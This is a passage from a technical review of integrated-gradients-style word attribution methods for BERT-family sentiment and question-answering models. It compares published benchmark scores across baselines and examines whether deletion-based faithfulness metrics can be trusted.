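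Ancona and colleagues describe the conflict between IG and occlusion using a property called sensitivity-$n$. A method has it if, for every group of $n$ features, the group's attributions add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$, and IG satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. When the features are words, exact SIG scores satisfy it for single words, and IG scores satisfy it for the whole sentence.

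The example of "nail" and "coffin" shows why no method can satisfy both requirements in general. The single-word requirement is met only if each word scores 1, but the requirement for the pair is met only if the two scores add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

They also measured how close each method comes by drawing 100 random groups of features for each input and group size, then correlating each group's summed attributions with the actual change in output. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the groups grew. They also removed pixels from handwritten digits one at a time, starting with the highest attributions. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's order had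 the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion is better at finding the few most important features and IG at capturing the effects of many features together. SIG should share occlusion's strength and weakness, though the digit test is weak evidence of how many words must be removed before IG catches up.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This seems right for "hideous" and "confusing". A score of ½ gives each word an equal share of the classifier's prediction, while a score of 0 means that the prediction would not change if one of the words were missing.

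### Shapley values average over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a sentence, they start from the baseline and add the words one at a time. Each word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all possible orders:

$$\phi_w = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{w\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{w\}) - v(S)\big]$$

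Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the output when the words in $S$ have their real embeddings and the rest have the baseline embedding. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $w$.

Each order is also a path, on which one word moves at a time while the others stay fixed. The effect of each step is therefore the difference between two outputs, whatever route the word takes from the baseline to its real embedding. If the baseline is a token, Shapley values depend only on token sequences, as leave-one-out scores do. But Shapley values also satisfy completeness, because the steps in every order add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

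The leave-one-out score is a word's effect in the orders where it comes last, which make up $1/n$ of all orders, or 4% for a 25-word sentence. "Nail" has an effect of 1 if it comes after "coffin" and 0 if it comes before, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is ½. "Hideous" has an effect of 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also ½. Enguehard's proposal for left-to-right models, in the version that replaces later words with the baseline, uses only one order.

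IG matches the Shapley values in both examples because the output is linear in each strength when the other is fixed. More generally, if $k$ words interact through the product of their strengths, IG gives each word $\int_0^1 t^{k-1}\,dt = 1/k$. The Shapley value is also $1/k$, because the product is zero until the last word is added, and each word is equally likely to be last.

IG and Shapley values stop agreeing when the output is nonlinear between the corners. The function $F = a^2b$ has the same four corner values as $ab$, so the Shapley values are still ½ each, but IG gives ⅔ to the first word and ⅓ to the second. The difference comes entirely from points where a word is partly present, which never occur in real text. Someone who distrusts the model's behavior at such points but wants scores that add up to the total could therefore use Shapley values instead of searching for a better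 path.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because 25 words have about 34 million subsets. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as one reason to prefer IG. Averaging over a few random orders takes far less. Each order needs 24 outputs besides those for the baseline and the full sentence, so ten orders take at most 242 forward passes, compared with 250 gradient evaluations for SIG with 10 steps. Ten orders would give noisy estimates, but the scores would still add up to exactly the right total. Another option is to fit the values to a sample of masked inputs, as Schoinaki did with 300 masked versions of each inscription.

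Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that combinations of input and baseline may be very different from anything in the training data, which could distort the attributions. For text, how different they are depends on how many words are missing. On average, half of the other words are missing when a word is added, whereas BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens. The leave-one-out score hides only one word, which is 4% of a 25-word sentence and well within that range.

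Sarpong and Commey also describe a way to define absence without a baseline, in which $v(S)$ is the average output over realistic inputs that contain the features in $S$. For text, this would mean filling each gap with words that fit the context. The two definitions can give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. If nearly every realistic sentence with "the nail in the" continues with "coffin", filling the gap will almost always restore the original word. The leave-one-out score for "coffin" would then be close to zero under this definition, even for a model whose output depends on the word and that can't predict it when it is masked.

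## How the variants score on sentiment and question-answering models

Three papers tested these methods on almost the same benchmark. Sanyal and Ren set it up for DIG in 2021, Enguehard reused it for SIG in 2023, and Sinha Roy and Kundu used it for UDIG in 2024. Each paper reports that its own method did best overall. But the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, because plain IG does worse than DIG when both start from padding tokens and better when both start from mask tokens.

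### Three scores for a ranking of words

All three papers take the words that a method scores highest, remove them or keep only them, and measure how the model's confidence changes. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts for a sentence $x$, and $p(\hat y \mid x)$ the probability it gives that class. The top words are the 20% with the highest scores. Write $x_{\text{pad}}$ for the sentence with padding in place of the top words, $x_{\text{rest}}$ for the sentence without them, and $x_{\text{top}}$ for the top words alone. Over $N$ sentences, the three metrics are

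$$\text{Log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \ln\frac{p(\hat y \mid x_{\text{pad}})}{p(\hat y \mid x)}$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\text{top}})\big]$$

If a method has found the words the model relies on, removing them should lower the probability a lot, which makes log-odds strongly negative and comprehensiveness high. Keeping only those words should leave the probability almost unchanged, which makes sufficiency low. Sanyal and Ren print the formula for comprehensiveness with its two terms reversed, but their scores are positive, so they must have computed it as above. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) defines sufficiency the same way but averages it over several cutoffs instead of using one.

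Take the sentence "the movie was good!", which has five tokens if we count the exclamation mark, so the top 20% is one token. Suppose that the model gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. One attribution method ranks "good" first and another ranks "movie" first. With invented probabilities, and assuming that padding a word has the same effect as deleting it, the two methods would score as follows:

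| Top word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| movie | 0.94 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The name "log-odds" is misleading, because the metric is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities rather than odds. An average score of −0.950 means the probability falls to a geometric mean of $e^{-0.950} = 39\%$ of its original value. The metric has no lower limit. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.05, log-odds is −2.94. If it drops to 0.005, log-odds is −5.25, although comprehensiveness only rises from 0.90 to 0.945. A few sentences with extreme drops can therefore dominate the average.

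All three metrics depend only on which words are in the top 20%, not on their order or the size of their scores. For a sentence of 25 tokens, two methods get the same result if they pick the same top five.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six metrics by how reliably they score relatively faithful attributions above random ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. This is some reason to trust them more than log-odds when the metrics disagree, but a metric that passes this test could still be poor at ranking two reasonable methods.

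### Models and data

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors for tasks such as classification and don't generate text. They date from 2018 and 2019, and their standard base versions have roughly 65 to 125 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. The results below may therefore not carry over to the left-to-right models discussed above.

For each of the three models, Sanyal and Ren used public versions already fine-tuned for sentiment on SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, making nine settings. They tested all 1,821 sentences in the SST2 test set and report sampling 2,000 reviews each from the IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes test sets. Sinha Roy and Kundu give the size of the Rotten Tomatoes test set as 1,066, so Sanyal and Ren's sample was probably smaller than stated. Both papers report nearly identical scores for IG with DistilBERT on Rotten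 Tomatoes, which suggests that they used the same sentences.

The number of interpolation points hardly affects the scores. On SST2 with DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren measured log-odds for IG of −0.984 with 10 points and −0.940 with 300, while DIG stayed between −1.242 and −1.259 over that range. A more accurate integral evidently didn't improve the choice of top words. The length of DIG's neighbor lists mattered a little more, with log-odds ranging from −1.194 to −1.277. A difference of less than about 0.08 between DIG and another method could therefore come from tuning.

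### 2021: DIG ahead of IG with padding

In the 2021 experiments, both IG and DIG started from the padding token. The table gives DIG's scores with the Greedy rule for choosing anchor words. Each cell lists log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in that order.

| Setting | IG | DIG (Greedy) |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.950 / 0.248 / 0.275 | −1.222 / 0.310 / 0.237 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.738 / 0.222 / 0.250 | −0.756 / 0.218 / 0.215 |
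| SST2, BERT | −0.670 / 0.237 / 0.396 | −0.879 / 0.292 / 0.374 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.446 / 0.182 / 0.224 | −0.878 / 0.319 / 0.133 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.733 / 0.226 / 0.084 | −0.683 / 0.198 / 0.100 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.641 / 0.107 / 0.295 | −1.152 / 0.221 / 0.240 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 / 0.208 / 0.189 | −0.501 / 0.257 / 0.184 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.368 / 0.149 / 0.317 | −0.393 / 0.148 / 0.294 |
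| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.789 / 0.203 / 0.418 | −1.056 / 0.267 / 0.416 |

The MaxCount rule gave DIG its best log-odds on SST2 with DistilBERT, −1.259. Removing DIG's top words cut the probability to 28% of its original value, compared with 39% for IG's top words.

Sanyal and Ren report that DIG, using the better of the two rules in each setting, outperformed all the other methods on every metric in eight of the nine settings, the exception being RoBERTa on IMDB. This is slightly overstated, because IG's comprehensiveness was 0.001 higher for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. With the Greedy rule alone, DIG beat IG on log-odds in eight settings, but on all three metrics in only six. The other three settings all used RoBERTa. On DistilBERT and BERT, the gains in log-odds and comprehensiveness were mostly large, especially on IMDB, where the reviews are longer.

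DIG also did worse on one metric than gradient × input, a much simpler method that multiplies the gradient at the real sentence by the input and needs no path. On BERT, gradient × input had better sufficiency on all three datasets, for example 0.366 against DIG's 0.374 on SST2. This result may not be stable, since Enguehard later measured a much worse 0.439 for gradient × input in the same setting.

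The size of DIG's lead depended on how many words Sanyal and Ren removed. On SST2 with DistilBERT, they found no gap between the methods when they removed only the top 5% of words, about one word in a typical sentence. The gap grew as they removed more words and then levelled off. IG was about as good as DIG at finding the most important word but worse at finding the next few.

### What human readers preferred

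Sanyal and Ren also asked people to compare explanations. They chose 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from SST2, classified by DistilBERT, and 50 from Rotten Tomatoes, classified by BERT. Annotators saw each sentence with the model's prediction and three sets of colored highlights, one each from DIG, IG and GradShap (a method that approximates Shapley values with gradients). They ranked the three sets from 1 (best) to 3 by how well each justified the prediction.

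Annotators preferred DIG to IG on both datasets, giving it a lower mean rank (p < 0.001 on SST2 and p < 0.0001 on Rotten Tomatoes). But they could only judge whether the highlighted words looked like good reasons for the prediction, not whether the model had used them. They would favor a method that highlights "appealing" in a positive review even if the model relied on something else. The study also covered only two settings. Neither used RoBERTa, and both were among those where DIG beat IG on the metrics.

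Sanyal and Ren show ten example sentences and judge DIG's highlights more plausible in seven and IG's in three. They warn against choosing a method based on such examples.

People also disagree about which words matter. In a different human study, Aghababaei and colleagues had three psychologists judge how well IG picked out the words that express agency in 178 short texts. Two of them agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The third agreed only weakly with each of the others, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.30. Agency is subtler than sentiment, so annotators of film reviews may agree more.

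### 2023: the order reverses with the mask token

Enguehard repeated the experiments and added SIG. IG and SIG used 50 points, while DIG used 30 and again followed the Greedy rule. The main change was that all three methods now used the mask token as the baseline. The cells again show log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Setting | IG | DIG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −1.96 / 0.445 / 0.151 | −1.69 / 0.384 / 0.167 | −2.02 / 0.473 / 0.099 |
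| SST2, RoBERTa | −1.44 / 0.405 / 0.226 | −0.824 / 0.263 / 0.278 | −1.62 / 0.440 / 0.216 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.981 / 0.345 / 0.352 | −0.777 / 0.287 / 0.345 | −1.19 / 0.392 / 0.312 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −1.50 / 0.534 / 0.043 | −0.779 / 0.304 / 0.133 | −1.95 / 0.564 / 0.004 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −1.35 / 0.441 / 0.033 | −0.663 / 0.186 / 0.108 | −1.37 / 0.404 / 0.000 |
| IMDB, BERT | −1.58 / 0.302 / 0.224 | −1.06 / 0.207 / 0.232 | −2.12 / 0.364 / 0.124 |
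| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.540 / 0.341 / 0.163 | −0.487 / 0.273 / 0.181 | −0.533 / 0.331 / 0.134 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.787 / 0.354 / 0.242 | −0.426 / 0.223 / 0.286 | −0.869 / 0.361 / 0.251 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −1.19 / 0.307 / 0.410 | −1.05 / 0.293 / 0.414 | −1.52 / 0.390 / 0.349 |

IG now beat DIG on log-odds and comprehensiveness in all nine settings. On sufficiency, it did better in eight and was worse by 0.007 on SST2 with BERT. On IMDB, IG's comprehensiveness was more than twice DIG's for RoBERTa and almost twice for DistilBERT.

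SIG beat DIG on every metric in every setting and beat IG in 23 of 27 comparisons. The four exceptions were comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB, log-odds and comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, and sufficiency for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. Only the first gap was large, with SIG scoring 0.404 and IG 0.441. SIG's sufficiency for RoBERTa on IMDB was practically zero, so the model was on average as confident when given only the fifth of a review's words that SIG ranked highest as when given the whole review.

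Enguehard also ran all three methods with the padding token, and the results match the 2021 pattern. DIG beat IG on comprehensiveness in all nine settings, on log-odds in all but one (RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes), and on sufficiency in all but one (BERT on Rotten Tomatoes). DIG even beat IG for RoBERTa on IMDB, where it had lost in 2021. SIG did better than both on every metric in every setting. Since the same researcher got both orders of IG and DIG by changing the token, the reversal doesn't come from a difference between two research groups' code.

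Log-odds can't tell us how much each method gained from the change, because the metric itself seems to have changed too. Gradient × input has no baseline, so its ranking of words should be the same in both sets of runs. On SST2 with BERT, its comprehensiveness (0.092) and sufficiency (0.439) did stay the same, but its log-odds went from −0.454 in the padding runs to −0.263 in the mask runs. Enguehard apparently replaced the top words with whichever token served as the baseline, and the two replacements affect the model differently. Log-odds are therefore comparable within the table above but not between the two sets of runs. Comprehensiveness doesn't seem to have this problem:

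| Comprehensiveness | IG, padding | IG, mask | DIG, padding | DIG, mask | SIG, padding | SIG, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
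| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.390 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.413 |

Switching from padding to the mask token doubled IG's average, from 0.194 to 0.386, but hardly changed DIG's. With padding, DIG led IG by 0.05, about a quarter of IG's gain from the switch.

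The switch also cut SIG's average lead over IG in comprehensiveness from 0.20 with padding to 0.03 with the mask token. In this benchmark, IG with the mask token did about as well as SIG with padding and took a small fraction of the computation. SIG kept more of its lead in sufficiency, where the average gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.04.

Enguehard concludes that the results seem to undermine Sanyal and Ren's intuition that the discreteness of word embeddings is an important factor. The results show that DIG's advantage over IG depends on a particular baseline. The case against DIG itself is a little weaker. Sanyal and Ren chose its settings with padding in mind, and Enguehard kept the 30 points, so a version tuned for the mask token might score higher, though it would need to improve a lot to match IG.

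Tests by Aghababaei and colleagues showed that the mask token is not always the better choice. But it can also be used outside models like BERT. Diffusion language models also learn to fill in masked tokens, at any position in a text, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses IG with a mask baseline on one of these models.

### How large a difference is meaningful

Enguehard reports no error bars and explains in the paper's checklist that each result is a single run because the results are not random. IG does give the same scores each time for a fixed model and sentence, but the results are still uncertain because they depend on the choice of sentences and fine-tuned model and on the details of the code.

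All three papers ran IG, so comparing their IG scores gives some idea of how large these effects are. For RoBERTa on IMDB with padding, Sanyal and Ren measured a comprehensiveness of 0.226 and Enguehard measured 0.169. A different sample of reviews probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if the change in probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 across reviews, which is a high guess, the standard error of an average over 2,000 reviews is only 0.011. Some other part of the setup probably differed, perhaps the fine-tuned model. The two papers agree closely in other settings, such as DistilBERT on SST2, where they measured 0.248 and 0.251.

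Comparisons between methods within one paper are more reliable, because every method explains the same model on the same sentences. Still, gaps like the 0.010 between IG and SIG for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes are too small to support a conclusion. Using the mask token improves IG's comprehensiveness by 0.106 to 0.348, which is far too much to dismiss.

### 2024: UDIG and a mismatch of baselines

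Sinha Roy and Kundu compared UDIG with IG and DIG on BERT and DistilBERT. They left out SIG and also RoBERTa, the model on which DIG had done worst. They used the full test sets of SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes but only about 650 reviews from IMDB.

| Setting | IG | DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.950 / 0.248 / 0.275 | −1.229 / 0.301 / 0.238 | −1.653 / 0.389 / 0.165 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.670 / 0.237 / 0.396 | −0.835 / 0.293 / 0.371 | −1.024 / 0.293 / 0.342 |
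| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.569 / 0.209 / 0.166 | −0.566 / 0.218 / 0.174 | −0.966 / 0.365 / 0.133 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.598 / 0.145 / 0.357 | −0.739 / 0.141 / 0.321 | −1.082 / 0.191 / 0.314 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 / 0.208 / 0.190 | −0.482 / 0.245 / 0.193 | −0.531 / 0.273 / 0.191 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.935 / 0.250 / 0.401 | −0.912 / 0.233 / 0.416 | −1.073 / 0.280 / 0.409 |

UDIG had the best score in 15 of these 18 comparisons. It tied with DIG on comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2, and IG had slightly better sufficiency on Rotten Tomatoes with both models. DIG beat IG less consistently than in 2021, and did worse than IG on all three metrics for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

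However, the methods in Sinha Roy and Kundu's table don't seem to use the same baseline. UDIG uses the mask token, while the IG scores on SST2 match, to three decimals and for both models, those that Sanyal and Ren published in 2021 for IG with padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu also describe padding as DIG's baseline. At least on SST2, UDIG therefore differs from the older methods in both its path and its baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu say that the mask token gave better results in their case, but they report no scores for UDIG with padding, so readers can't separate the effects of the two changes using their paper alone.

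Enguehard's results with the mask token offer a rough way to do it. The comparison crosses two papers, so it inherits all the differences in setup discussed above. It should be most reliable on SST2, where the two papers' padding scores for IG nearly coincide, and least reliable on IMDB, where Sinha Roy and Kundu used a much smaller sample. The table gives comprehensiveness only:

| Setting | IG as reported in 2024 | IG with mask, 2023 | DIG with mask, 2023 | UDIG with mask, 2024 |
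|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.365 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.145 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.280 |

IG does better than UDIG in all six settings when it also uses the mask token as its baseline. On log-odds it does better in five, scoring −1.96 against UDIG's −1.653 for DistilBERT on SST2, and on sufficiency it does better in four. UDIG's apparent gain over IG could come entirely from the baseline, and its path may even have made its results worse.

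UDIG also scores very close to DIG with the mask token. On SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, their comprehensiveness never differs by more than 0.013. If the comparison is fair, spreading the points evenly along the line made almost no difference to which words ranked highest, even though it lowered the integration error.

The same problem affects the test with equal running time. On Rotten Tomatoes, UDIG with 10 points had better comprehensiveness (0.285) than IG with 60 points (0.242). But Enguehard got 0.307 for BERT on this dataset using IG with 50 points and the mask token.

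### Question answering on SQuAD

Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested question answering, using 950 pairs of questions and passages sampled from SQuAD. The BERT model produces one output for the start of the answer and one for the end, so each method explains them separately. They raised the cutoff from 20% to 50% of the tokens. They never masked the token that separates the question from the passage, because the model cannot tell the two apart without it.

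| Method | Comprehensiveness, start | Sufficiency, start | Comprehensiveness, end | Sufficiency, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.732 | 0.472 | 0.738 | 0.491 |
| DIG | 0.724 | 0.523 | 0.735 | 0.531 |
| UDIG | 0.742 | 0.446 | 0.751 | 0.468 |

UDIG came first on all four measures and DIG came last. The comprehensiveness scores differ by at most 0.018. Masking half of the tokens probably destroys the answer under almost any sensible ranking, so the methods can differ only slightly. A random ranking would show how much of the 0.73 comes from the masking alone, but the paper doesn't include one. The sufficiency scores differ more, and DIG did clearly worse than IG. UDIG again used the mask token as its baseline, which may also explain its sufficiency leads of 0.026 and 0.023 over IG.

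### A different bent path in 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) more recently tested a path that isn't straight on similar models. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between baseline and input into components, and adds the most prominent components first. It was designed for images, where this order runs from coarse shapes to fine detail. A setting called overlap controls how much the components are added at the same time, and at high overlap the path is almost the straight line that IG uses.

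For text, the paper used 500 examples in each of four settings and scored the methods with DiffID, which is higher when adding a method's top-ranked words restores the prediction quickly and deleting them destroys it quickly. With an overlap of 0.1, the bent path scored lower than IG on SST2 with DistilBERT (0.214 against 0.272) and BERT (0.225 against 0.268), and on IMDB with BERT (0.159 against 0.228). With an overlap of 0.7, these three scores rose to just below those of IG. The bent path scored higher than IG only on IMDB with the larger version of BERT (0.175 against 0.162), where gradient × input scored higher than both (0.195). The paper's explanation is that the components in a table of word embeddings generally aren't ordered from coarse to fine meaning.

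## What the scores show about paths and about faithfulness

Sanyal and Ren argue that DIG does better than IG because its interpolation points lie closer to real words. If so, paths with a lower word-approximation error (WAE) should produce better word scores.

### Does a lower WAE go with better scores?

Sanyal and Ren calculated the correlation between WAE and log-odds in each of their nine settings. More negative log-odds are better, so a positive correlation means that paths closer to real words did better.

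| Model | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.22 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The average correlation is 0.32, or 0.45 excluding RoBERTa on IMDB, where DIG lost to IG. Sanyal and Ren call the correlation weak and say it is hard to tell whether a lower WAE causes better scores.

Each correlation is computed from only three points, one each for IG, DIG with the Greedy rule and DIG with MaxCount. With three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, a correlation beyond ±0.5 occurs by chance two times in three, and one beyond ±0.98 about one time in eight. The entry for RoBERTa on SST2 also seems to be wrong. It is given as 0.00, but the published scores give 0.72. The other eight entries match the published scores to within about 0.01. Correcting the error would raise the average to 0.40, but each correlation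 would still come from only three points.

Comparing the two versions of DIG is more informative, because they differ only in how they choose anchor words. MaxCount had the lower WAE in all nine settings but the better log-odds in only two. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, it lowered WAE from 0.251 to 0.178 but worsened log-odds from −1.056 to −0.874.

The experiments with neighbor lists of different lengths, on DistilBERT with SST2, also count against the explanation. IG had a WAE of 0.344 and log-odds of −0.950. With lists of 30 words, DIG's WAE was not much lower, at 0.310, but its log-odds were −1.263. With lists of 500 words, its WAE fell to 0.227, while its log-odds stayed almost the same, at −1.259. The shorter lists therefore gave DIG its full improvement in log-odds over IG with less than a third of the reduction in WAE.

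### Random anchor words do almost as well

Sanyal and Ren also tested whether the search for anchor words matters, again on DistilBERT. They chose anchor words at random instead, either from the whole vocabulary or from the current word's neighbor list, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The table gives log-odds, which they averaged over five runs for the random versions.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
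|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.950 | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random word from the vocabulary | −1.217 ± 0.024 | −0.834 ± 0.021 | −0.474 ± 0.003 |
| Random neighbor | −1.247 ± 0.013 | −0.854 ± 0.015 | −0.460 ± 0.010 |
| DIG, Greedy | −1.222 | −0.878 | −0.501 |
| DIG, MaxCount | −1.259 | −0.795 | −0.467 |

Anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary gave 86% of the best DIG version's gain over IG on SST2, 90% on IMDB and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren conclude that their search rules help, but they compare the random versions with whichever rule did better on each dataset. The weaker rule on SST2, Greedy, beat random words by only 0.005, and the weaker rule on the other two datasets, MaxCount, did worse than random words. They also say that random neighbors improve on random words, but this is not true on Rotten Tomatoes.

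DIG's gains therefore can't come mainly from a careful choice of anchor words. Sanyal and Ren take the result as evidence that being close to any real word helps, because a random anchor is still a real word. But they report no WAE for the random versions, and Monotonize may move the points far from their anchors. Suppose that in each coordinate, the values for the original word, the baseline and a random anchor are like three independent draws from one distribution. The anchor's value then lies between the other two a third of the time, and Monotonize replaces the values in the other two thirds of the coordinates with ones close to the original word's. The first interpolation point would be a mixture of two unrelated words and might not be close to either.

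Alternatively, leaving the straight line may help whether or not the new path passes near words. On a bent path, words and coordinates no longer change in proportion to one another, and steps of different lengths give some gradients more weight than others. Bending the path by the same amount in random directions, away from real words, could separate the two explanations, but Sanyal and Ren didn't run this control.

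Either explanation also has to account for the reversal with the mask token as the baseline, where DIG scored worse than IG. If closeness to real words improved scores by itself, it should have helped there too. It seems more likely that the straight line from the padding token gives IG particularly poor scores, and that almost any other path improves them.

### Deleting words also produces unfamiliar inputs

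DIG and SIG exist because IG computes gradients on inputs unlike real text, but the metrics on which they score better also use such inputs. Comprehensiveness deletes a fifth of the words in a sentence, and sufficiency deletes the other four fifths.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject a common version of the objection, that we can't tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They argue that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the words caused the prediction to change.

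Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to treat words as evidence. But the model isn't trained on inputs with missing words, so its response to them may depend heavily on its random starting weights and other chance factors in training. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, we mask the word and compare the outputs. Every such explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token, which the model was never trained to get right.

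To test how much the method of removing words matters, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SST2 and SNLI (pairs of sentences in which the model judges whether one follows from the other). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed words. For BERT on SST2, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on SST2, deleting the words, as comprehensiveness does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention.

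Their remedy is to include such inputs in training. Each batch contains every example twice, once complete and once with most of its words removed at random, with the same label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The remedy also changed how attribution methods compared. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on many partly masked versions of a text. With ordinary models on SNLI, its sufficiency was much better than IG's (20.0 against 43.8, where lower is better), but the gap narrowed after the additional training (27.1 against 32.9). Anchors, which looks for words that fix the prediction almost regardless of the other words, did better than LIME before the additional training (11.9) and worse after it (31.0).

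These shifts show that the metrics depend strongly on how a model handles missing words. They don't show which ranking was right for the ordinary models, because the additional training may change which words a model relies on. The three papers on DIG, SIG and UDIG used models without this training, so part of the differences they report could arise because the models weren't trained to handle missing words.

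### Methods that resemble the test

An attribution method can also do well simply because it computes something similar to the metric. This concern applies to SIG in particular, since its exact word scores are leave-one-out scores.

Zhou and Shah (2022) prove in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that leave-one-out scores give the best possible result on two metrics. One records whether removing the highest-scoring word changes the predicted class. The other compares the ranking of the words with the ranking of the drops in output when each word is removed separately. If SIG replaced removed words in the same way as these metrics, its exact scores would also give the best possible result on both, but we would learn nothing new about the model from that.

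The metrics in the DIG and SIG papers remove several words at once, so this proof doesn't cover them. Zhou and Shah also tested several methods with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of words, on a RoBERTa sentiment model. Their IG runs started from zero embeddings.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
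| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

Leave-one-out did slightly worse than IG on comprehensiveness and slightly better on sufficiency. LIME and SHAP, which consider many combinations of missing words, did better than both. Leave-one-out's resemblance to the metrics therefore does not guarantee high scores, and the lead Enguehard measured for SIG over IG was not inevitable.

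The last row comes from searching directly for the word ranking that scores best on the metrics. The algorithm tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until it has ranked the whole sentence. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts these metrics would use a method that only approximates this ranking. They found that the search's rankings also did well on other metrics and in tests where the important words were known, which counts against the worry that the search exploits quirks of the metric.

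They conclude that every evaluation metric defines an explanation method that scores best on it, and that for every method we can construct a metric on which it scores best. SIG's high comprehensiveness therefore shows that it is good at finding words whose joint removal lowers the model's confidence. To call this faithfulness, we also need an argument that removing words is the right test.

### Is the effect of deletion what faithfulness means?

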